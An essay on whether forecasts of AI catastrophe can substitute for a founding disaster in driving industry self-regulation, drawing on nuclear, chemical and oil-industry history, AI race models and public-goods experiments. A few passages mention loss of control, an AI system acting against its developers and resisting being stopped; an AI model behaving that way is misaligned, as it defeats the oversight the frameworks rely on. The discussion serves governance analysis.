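# Can Forecasts of AI Catastrophe Replace a Founding Disaster in AI Safety Frameworks?

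## How accidents produced industry self-regulation, and where frontier AI stood in 2023

Industry self-regulation means rules that firms set and enforce for themselves or each other without being legally required to. Its best-known examples followed accidents. US nuclear operators set up a joint inspection body in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that year. Canada's chemical producers' association made a safety code compulsory for its members after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A founding disaster is an accident that leads an industry to create rules or a body to police itself.

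The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models began to regulate themselves without first having an accident like Three Mile Island. From 2023 they published policies on how they would test for and limit catastrophic risks from those models, because they expected that a catastrophe could happen. The nuclear case shows how much an accident can contribute to self-regulation, and it is an open question whether the expectation of one can contribute as much.

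### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators failed. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not know that coolant was escaping. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partly melted. The roughly two million people in the area received about 1 millirem of radiation on average, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable health effects.

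In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk later in 1979, after the accident, the head of a Michigan utility, John Selby, said that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". In April, utilities had formed an oversight committee of eight senior executives. A second committee, under the nuclear power trade association, recommended a permanent institute to address how companies ran their plants. An NRC memorandum, *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (Mattson, 1979), dates the public announcement to June 28, three months after the accident.

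In its October report, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" and suggested that the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could do this. INPO was formally established that December. Some later accounts, including Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, trace INPO to the commission's recommendation, but the utilities had begun creating it before the commission reported.

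They had not started before the accident, though they had reason to. About two years earlier, the industry had a near miss, an event that did little harm but could have done great harm under slightly different conditions, and a written forecast, and it did little about either. According to *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the crisis, a similar chain of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977 and ended safely when an operator closed a valve through which coolant was escaping. In the same year, an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how a water-level reading could mislead operators about the amount of coolant in the core, the mistake the operators at Three Mile Island later made. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC both received drafts, but neither found them urgent or convincing enough to pursue.

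The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail. At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site. The team examined operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched staff work through simulator exercises. INPO passed useful lessons on to other plants without naming the site they came from.

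The pressure on a weak plant came mainly from the other companies. Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities into a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant in Michigan, told Claims Journal in 2010 that the industry "knows we sink or swim together". He was describing shared fate, in which one firm's accident would damage every firm in the industry.

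Insurance premiums added financial pressure to the embarrassment. Nuclear plants insure against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums to the sites with the best INPO ratings. It also requires its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. By the time of the oil spill inquiry, no utility had tried the second option. Selby had predicted in 1979 that INPO membership would be voluntary but that insurance would probably depend on it.

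INPO built its authority over years, with help from the regulator, the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they found employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and in 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. According to the National Commission, this was when utilities understood that INPO had real power, nearly nine years after its founding.

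It is harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants. US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 per cent in the late 2000s, and utility officials give INPO much of the credit. Those officials have a stake in the matter, and running time is at best an indirect measure of safety. But the oil spill inquiry also cautiously concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, and Rees judged INPO very favourably in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island.

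### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry is the second case, and a weaker one. The leak at Bhopal in December 1984 exposed more than 500,000 people to a toxic gas and killed an estimated 8,000 within two weeks, according to *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, the account published by the Canadian chemical industry's own association, CIAC. The association had already drafted a statement of safety principles in 1979, as accidents abroad turned the public against the industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe it as a page of good intentions that bound nobody. Several firms still balked at signing, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it. After Bhopal the association made signing a condition of membership, though by CIAC's count 96 per cent of members had signed by then, so the holdouts may have been few. The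 programme, called Responsible Care, later added detailed codes of practice, and US manufacturers adopted their own version at the end of the decade. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of American firms inside and outside the programme during its first years. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The US association required no outside checks and had never expelled a company for falling short. The study measured emissions rather than accidents, so it does not show whether members' plants became less likely to leak.

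Accidents also preceded reform outside these two industries. The US Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* and 129 people in 1963, and had a new safety certification system within 54 days. Exxon introduced a company-wide safety system in 1992, three years after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The National Commission recounts both cases and also describes offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Operators in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, and for much of that period their trade association resisted a rule that would have required every company to have a safety management system. The rule came in 2010, after the blowout. This pattern in well-known cases doesn't prove that accidents cause good self-regulation, because people remember the cases in which something changed.

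### Frontier AI before any accident

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in 2023. By the time of an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published new or updated frameworks, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and noted that most such efforts remained voluntary.

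A typical framework rests on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For each threshold, the developer makes an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer will either have the stated safeguards in place or delay the work.

Three kinds of catastrophe recur in these documents. A model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon. It might carry out or assist a cyberattack on a scale that human attackers could not manage. Or developers might lose control of an AI system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it.

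No AI disaster comparable to the founding disasters had occurred when the first frameworks appeared in 2023. Criminals were already using AI for fraud, and AI systems had done harm in other ways, but no single event had shaken the whole industry. An event can do that without killing anyone. Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but it wrecked a reactor, frightened the public and helped to stop the nuclear industry from expanding in the United States for three decades.

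Frontier AI developers had an anticipated catastrophe instead of a founding disaster, meaning a forecast of large-scale harm that serves as a reason to act now. The forecast need not come with a date or a probability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Developers face much the same choice.

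In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI. How far the nuclear lessons apply to AI depends partly on how much of INPO's influence came from its methods, which AI companies could copy, and how much came from the memory of a core meltdown.

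### Starting self-regulation and sustaining it

To replace a founding disaster, a forecast would first have to start self-regulation. The AI safety frameworks exist, but the forecast may not have been the only reason companies adopted them. Canadian chemical producers wanted to prevent accidents, but Moffet and colleagues show that they also wanted to head off stricter laws. AI companies may have had mixed motives too.

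The other question is whether a forecast can persuade firms to keep accepting delays, limits or safeguards that lose them revenue, computing power or their lead over competitors. A firm gives up comparatively little by publishing a framework, even if the Canadian firms' lawyers would have called it a risk. It gives up a great deal by holding back a finished model that customers would pay for, and more if a rival is about to release something similar.

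This second question is harder, and the nuclear industry faced it under easier conditions than AI companies do. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that INPO dealt with few companies, that government regulation had already dampened competition among them, and that INPO was backed by the NRC's power to punish. Utilities could also recover their spending through rates set by state agencies, which the President's Commission urged to consider safety when deciding which costs customers should bear. RAND, a US policy research organisation, concluded from its study of frontier AI security that competitive pressures raise questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. A frontier developer that delays a model has no state agency to pass the cost on to its customers, and its competitors can release their models in the meantime.

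## What an accident supplies that a forecast may not

A developer that delays a model suffers the disadvantages immediately, while the disaster it hopes to avoid may never happen. An accident can make delay easier to accept. It proves that the harm can happen and gives engineers a cause to correct. Competitors can see from it that they will all suffer for one firm's mistake, and the threat of government punishment becomes more believable. It also happens in public, so every firm knows that the others have seen the same thing. Forecasts can have some of these effects, but to varying degrees.

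### Proof and a cause to correct

INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes Three Mile Island as the industry's "first significant wake-up call". After the 1979 accident, a utility could no longer treat a stuck valve and a misread water level as an unlikely combination. It had to explain why the combination that had melted a core in Pennsylvania could not occur at its own plant.

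Even a real accident can fail to persuade people. Downer's *In the shadow of Tomioka* examines why the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan did not overturn experts' long-standing claim that nuclear power is safe. It discusses the beliefs that meltdowns will not occur and that nuclear accidents are tolerable, both of which remained central to the debate after the accident.

A forecast offers weaker proof than an accident because a doubter can dispute every step between the present and the predicted harm. Developers can test some of these steps. If a model gives a novice useful advice on growing a pathogen, the company has evidence for one part of the route to an attack, but not that anyone would complete it. Such evidence leaves much open to dispute, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about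 what is safe.

Near misses fall between a forecast and a disaster, and some industries have rules for learning from them. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat data on near misses as an input to risk management. Blandford and May give similar advice in their study of the lessons of nuclear accidents, since small incidents may foreshadow larger ones. Industries can therefore learn without a disaster, but the nuclear industry failed to learn from its near miss at Davis-Besse.

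An accident also shows engineers where to start. The inquiry into Three Mile Island produced recommendations on training, management, emergency planning and much else, which Rees sorted into four themes: management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* adds a fifth lesson, on the design of operators' controls and displays. Early control rooms placed a much greater burden on operators in an emergency than later ones did.

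How well a forecast can replace this depends on how specific it is. A company that worries a chatbot will teach a novice to produce a pathogen can try to block those answers. It can do far less if it fears that a future system will escape its control in some way nobody has identified. In a blog essay on insurance, Reddy contrasts pricing nuclear risk with pricing AI risk. Nuclear insurers could build risk models because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited the ways a reactor could fail, and earlier incidents provided data. Frontier AI systems change quickly and fail in ways that people understand poorly, and there is no historical record from which to estimate how often AI catastrophes happen.

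### Rees on shared fate

Before Three Mile Island, according to Rees, the nuclear industry was fragmented and each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". A badly run plant had been its owner's problem, but the accident made it a threat to every company that owned a reactor. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his fellow executives in a speech, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Rees, quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). A licensee is a company licensed to run a reactor.

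In Rees's account, this dependence gave well-run companies a reason to care about maintenance and training at plants they did not own, so they accepted inspections by INPO and pressed weaker performers to improve. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation", meaning that a community of firms holds its members to shared standards. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the annual grades "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

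The same executives also had a common interest in keeping bad news quiet. Their shared fate made the companies willing to judge one another, but only if outsiders could not read the evaluations. INPO at first circulated its plant evaluations throughout the industry, and Rees noticed how tactful they were. The utilities' chief executives were nervous about what blunt written criticism might do to them, so INPO's inspectors softened it. INPO later sent each evaluation only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive told the oil spill inquiry that this had made discussion more candid.

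Some statistical evidence suggests that the weakest plants improved most. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after the accident, most of all at the plants where it had been highest. INPO was not the only reason for the industry's later record. Taylor and Wolak also point to mergers, pricing schemes that rewarded plants for running reliably, and the opening of wholesale electricity markets.

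Taylor and Wolak argue that shared fate was so strong in nuclear power because electricity has other sources. If the public turns against reactors, a country can close them and burn gas. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima, an accident on another continent. Banks don't face a comparable threat, because governments regard the financial sector as essential and will not close it after one firm fails. They conclude that finance lacks the built-in incentive that nuclear operators have to stop one another from taking excessive risks.

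After an AI disaster, a government might restrict every frontier developer, which would make each firm's prospects depend on the others' safety, as the utilities' did. Or customers might switch to a competitor's model, and the accident would help the other firms. The more an economy depends on AI, the more the developers' position resembles that of the banks. A forecast can describe a shared fate, but a company has to guess whether the forecast is right, whereas the nuclear utilities could see what happened to their own prospects after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

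Chemical companies could see from their share prices that they shared the consequences of one another's accidents. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that when one firm had an accident, the shares of companies with related operations fell in the following days, as Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports. These losses became much smaller after the industry set up Responsible Care. But King and Lenox had found no matching improvement in members' emissions, so sharing the consequences of accidents can also lead an industry to protect its reputation without improving its practices.

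Law can also create shared fate. Reddy describes how the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, makes every reactor operator help pay for a major accident at any plant. Each operator can therefore lose money through another's negligence, which gives it a reason to monitor other operators. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI developers without waiting for a disaster.

### Punishment, and a moment that everyone sees

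The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could embarrass a utility, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order a plant to close. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered a regulator's backing essential to self-policing and gave an example where it was missing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices.

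An accident makes the threat of punishment credible because officials then face a frightened public. A government can act on a forecast too, but companies can reply that the harm is hypothetical, and officials have to weigh the visible drawbacks of acting against a benefit no one can see. The threat of a lawsuit does not solve this problem. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that AI companies will discount their liability for a catastrophe because the damages would far exceed anything they could pay.

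An accident also creates what economists call common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Within days of Three Mile Island, every utility executive in the country had heard the news and could be sure that the others had too. A forecast spreads less evenly, partly because some of the evidence for it comes from a company's own unpublished tests. A developer that finds the evidence convincing may still suspect that its competitors do not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for developers to resolve this uncertainty.

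Firms can narrow the gap by publishing what goes wrong. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends sharing reports of AI incidents partly because they increase common knowledge of how AI systems may behave. Firms can also announce their fears, but announcements are easy to make and rivals may doubt that they are sincere.

### A simple model of restraint

Simple arithmetic shows how much each of these things matters. A firm that cares only about its own interests will restrain itself if

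*fall in risk caused by its restraint × its own loss in a catastrophe > gain from pressing on.*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lone firm gains 10 by pressing on, would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and can remove all of the risk by holding back. If it puts the risk at 5 per cent, holding back avoids an expected loss of 50. That is more than the 10 it would gain by pressing on, so it holds back. A more sceptical firm that puts the risk at 0.5 per cent would avoid an expected loss of only 5, so it presses on.

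Suppose the worried firm now has rivals that will press on whatever it does. It still puts the risk at 5 per cent, but its own restraint would cut that risk by only half a percentage point. The expected benefit of restraint drops to 5, so the firm presses on too. It now behaves just as the sceptic does, though it thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely.

Proof of danger affects only the sceptical firm, because the worried firm already believed the danger was real. If an accident persuades the sceptical firm that the risk is 2 per cent, restraint becomes worth 20 to that firm, and it holds back provided it has no rivals.

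Finding a correctable cause can change both firms' behaviour by making safety cheaper. If they learn that a repair costing 2 would remove as much risk as a delay costing 10, each will pay for the repair. Punishment acts on the same side of the inequality by reducing the gain from pressing on. A penalty of 6 would cut that gain from 10 to 4, and both firms would then hold back without changing their beliefs.

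Because the firms share the same fate, the worried firm has a reason to care about its rivals' conduct as well as its own. If every firm showed restraint, that would remove the full 5 per cent and be worth 50 to this firm, for the same sacrifice of 10. It would be rational for the firm to spend a good deal on a body that could get its rivals to show restraint too, which is roughly what the utilities did when they paid for INPO.

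Common knowledge matters because it changes what the firm expects its rivals to do. Suppose the worried firm thinks its restraint might lead all the others to follow. It needs to put the probability of this at only slightly more than one in nine for the expected fall in risk to pass one percentage point and the benefit to pass 10. An accident that every firm has watched could easily raise the firm's estimate that far. A forecast could too, if the firm had good reason to think its rivals believed it.

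The profit from continuing to operate can outweigh all of this, even in an industry that remembers its founding disaster. Taylor and Wolak worry about nuclear plants that sell into wholesale electricity markets. It costs such a plant about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour, and the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price, an owner who has doubts about a piece of equipment has a strong reason to keep the plant running. Under the older system of regulated rates, the owner had little to gain from taking that risk. No regulator limits what an AI developer can earn by releasing a model early.

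A company, by contrast, cannot lose more than it has. Reddy points out that once the possible damage exceeds this amount, spending more on safety does not further reduce the firm's expected costs. A forecast of a billion deaths therefore adds nothing to a company's expected financial loss if a thousand deaths would already bankrupt it. But it may matter a great deal to the people who run the company, who care about their own lives and their families. If the lone sceptic counted the loss as 10,000 instead of 1,000, even a 0.5 per cent risk would justify restraint. Forecasts of extreme harm probably influence companies mainly through these personal concerns, so their effect depends on who is in charge.

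### Racing when everyone knows the danger

The simple model takes the rivals' behaviour as given. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every team chooses its level of safety in response to the others. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

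A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 minus its "enmity" (*e*) if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is shortest when none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *se*, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is the level of enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.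 More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. A higher μ raises it, because skill then counts for more in the race and skipping precautions counts for less.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas produce these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
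|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes things worse in every row, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

Making teams' capabilities public can increase the risk of disaster, a result that surprised the researchers. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough of a margin to discourage the runner-up, and at maximum enmity its safety level equals its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Teams with no information about capabilities cannot tell when a race is close, so they do not react to it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International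 Technology Races*, a later paper, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, one of which is that states compete less when they discover a wide gap.

The information in question is about capabilities. The teams in this model already know the exact probability of a disaster at every level of safety, and they know that a disaster would ruin everyone. They have proof of the danger and a shared fate from the start, and they race anyway. If the model is even roughly right, an accident that only convinced AI developers of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

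An accident or a forecast could still help by reducing enmity, which measures how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. Each team rates outcomes on a scale from 0 for a disaster to 1 for its own success, so a team that comes to see disaster as far worse than it had thought will rate a rival's success closer to its own. In a two-team race with public capabilities and μ at 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

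Their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms care only about profit, and when the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. They can race at full speed or practise pacing, which means slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

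Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. If the risk is smaller than what each firm gives up when both slow down together, they cannot sustain pacing. If it is larger than what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not. Between these two levels, either can persist, and both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one numerical example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead that expects its rival to keep racing earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up.

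*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simpler game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when its risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and safe play is the only equilibrium when that risk is above 92 per cent. Both outcomes are possible in the wide range between, though the exact thresholds depend on the game's payoffs.

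In that range, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a shared shock could move an industry from racing to pacing even if nobody learned anything new about the risk. The public nature of an accident would help most here, and secrecy does the most damage. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm can hide its progress for long enough before releasing a model, it can build a lead that makes cheating worthwhile, and pacing collapses. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made teams safer, but their teams could not detect cheating and retaliate.

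### The case for acting on a forecast

One weakness of learning from accidents is that people tend to learn about the kind they have just had. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress and the oil companies improved tanker safety. The National Commission found that they made too little effort to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, and called this the classic mistake of "preparing to fight the last war". The industry also promised to pay for research on cleaning up spills, but forgot the promise as memories of the accident faded. Similarly, a cyberattack carried out with AI might lead developers to improve their defences against cyberattacks but leave them no better prepared to keep control of a system that resists them.

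The loss of the *Thresher* shows that an organisation can learn about more than the part that failed. The Navy's investigators traced the flooding to a faulty pipe joint, then examined specifications, shipyard practices, maintenance and record-keeping. The certification system that followed is still about flooding, but it covers everything that keeps water out of a submarine or allows it to recover. How much an organisation learns from an accident seems to depend on how widely its investigators choose to look.

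Forecasts can also deal with harms that have no precedent. Nobody in 2023 could have learned from past accidents how a model might help an amateur weapon-maker, and the developers had to reason about it in advance. But a specific, correct forecast can still have no effect, as happened with Michelson's analysis in 1977. Bill Campbell, a former senior manager at Shell, said that the company had ignored warnings he gave in 1999, before a gas leak killed two men on one of its North Sea platforms in 2003. Shell denied that it had operated at high levels of risk. People remember warnings like these because an accident followed, and forget the many that no accident followed. An executive who receives a new warning can't easily tell whether it will prove correct.

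The strongest argument for anticipation is that some disasters allow no second attempt. People can learn from an accident only if some of them survive and their institutions still function. An accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to hold an inquiry or set up a body like INPO. The absence of such a disaster in the past is also poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to remember one. Thomas concludes that if the AI companies' own warnings are right, regulation has to work before the harm occurs, through tests before release and mechanisms to stop a dangerous system.

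This argument is sound, but it applies only to the worst cases. Smaller accidents might come first and teach developers what they need to know. Waiting for them assumes that the first serious failure will be survivable and similar enough to later ones to be useful. That assumption seems more plausible for misuse by criminals, which can happen on any scale, than for loss of control, where a capable system might give little warning. The argument also doesn't show that developers will do what they ought to do. A company in a race may accept the argument and still find that it gains more by pressing on than by holding back.

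Fudenberg and Koh come closest to showing how expecting a disaster could be enough to restrain AI developers. A disaster in their model ends the game, so the firms never learn from one. When the firms hold back, they do so only because of what they expect to happen, without a government forcing them. But both firms know how quickly the danger grows as capabilities move ahead of safety. Real developers have to estimate this, and one that underestimates it will have the same reason to race as a firm that faces very little danger.

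## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to predicted catastrophe

Economists and psychologists have tested whether expecting a disaster can make people show restraint, using games simpler than Fudenberg and Koh's model. They give players money, tell them how they could lose it, and see whether they will pay to prevent the loss. No player has lived through the disaster beforehand, so any restraint comes from expecting it.

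### Paying to prevent a stated risk

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The probability of that loss, announced in advance, was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

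A student who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left if the group met its target. A student who paid nothing, in a group that missed the target, could expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Paying a fair share to meet the target therefore left a student better off on average at the highest risk, no better or worse off at the middle one and worse off at the lowest.

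Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent and none when it was 10 per cent. The groups with the lowest risk had little reason to give up half their money, so their failure is easy to understand. The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, because those students could afford to prevent a disaster they knew was almost certain.

### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

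Milinski's students knew how much they had to pay to be safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when people do not know this. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

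Eight of the ten groups contributed enough chips to reach the threshold when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten reached it in a second version, where the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Nine of those ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the loss did about as badly. A computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold at the end, and all 20 groups with an uncertain threshold incurred the loss.

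Each player's incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone contributes 15. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves a net 95 cents, since contributing it would have returned 5 cents, but the group then falls one chip short and the player loses €15. Withholding all 15 chips would save only €5.25. Nobody gains by cheating, a situation Barrett describes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* as one in which "nature herself enforces an agreement". This remains true if the loss is only €10, so uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

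When the threshold can lie anywhere from 100 to 200, only 200 chips guarantee safety. A player who keeps back one expensive chip still saves 95 cents, but now raises the probability of disaster by just one percentage point, an expected loss of 15 cents. Every player therefore keeps the chip. The worried firm in the restraint model continued for the same reason. Yet each player would have finished with €30 if they had all contributed everything, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed anything.

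On average, players with an uncertain threshold proposed a higher group target than players who knew the threshold, 166 chips instead of 152, and pledged slightly more, but their groups contributed only 77 chips instead of 151. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, whereas 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged when it was uncertain. Some admitted afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

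The most common contribution under an uncertain threshold was ten chips, exactly the number of cheap chips. Many players were willing to act against the danger as long as it cost them almost nothing. This result is the most relevant to costly restraint, because a company can also take the inexpensive steps, such as publishing a policy or running more tests, and stop before it has to delay a product.

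The theory also predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. Cooperation can hold only if the loss is at least the net cost of an expensive chip multiplied by the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95, the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges, all centred on 150.

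| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss (of 10) | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. No group in the 140–160 version had any chance, though its threshold was only slightly less certain.

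Warnings given partway through an experiment seem to help only if they are very precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people in Australia $40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute. Some groups knew that they needed to contribute $120 between them. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range. The share of groups that contributed at least $120 was 90 per cent with a known threshold, 30 per cent with an uncertain threshold and no warning, 40 per cent with a warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and 70 per cent with a warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

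The most precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the number of groups reaching $120 was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten groups per version. Even after that warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 ($22 per person) that would have made them completely safe.

All these players knew the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, some players knew neither the threshold nor how likely it was to lie at any given point, and cooperation fell the most among them. AI developers are in much the same position, because they don't know which capability would make a catastrophe possible and have no agreed way to calculate the odds.

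A capability threshold in a safety framework gives everyone a definite line, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the developer draws that line itself. In the experiments, a group that fell short of the threshold automatically suffered the loss. A developer that passes its own threshold without the promised safeguards may suffer no harm, so the temptation to cross it remains. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about the 2°C warming limit that governments adopted in Copenhagen in 2009. Scientists could not show that disaster began at that limit, and countries pledged too little to meet it.

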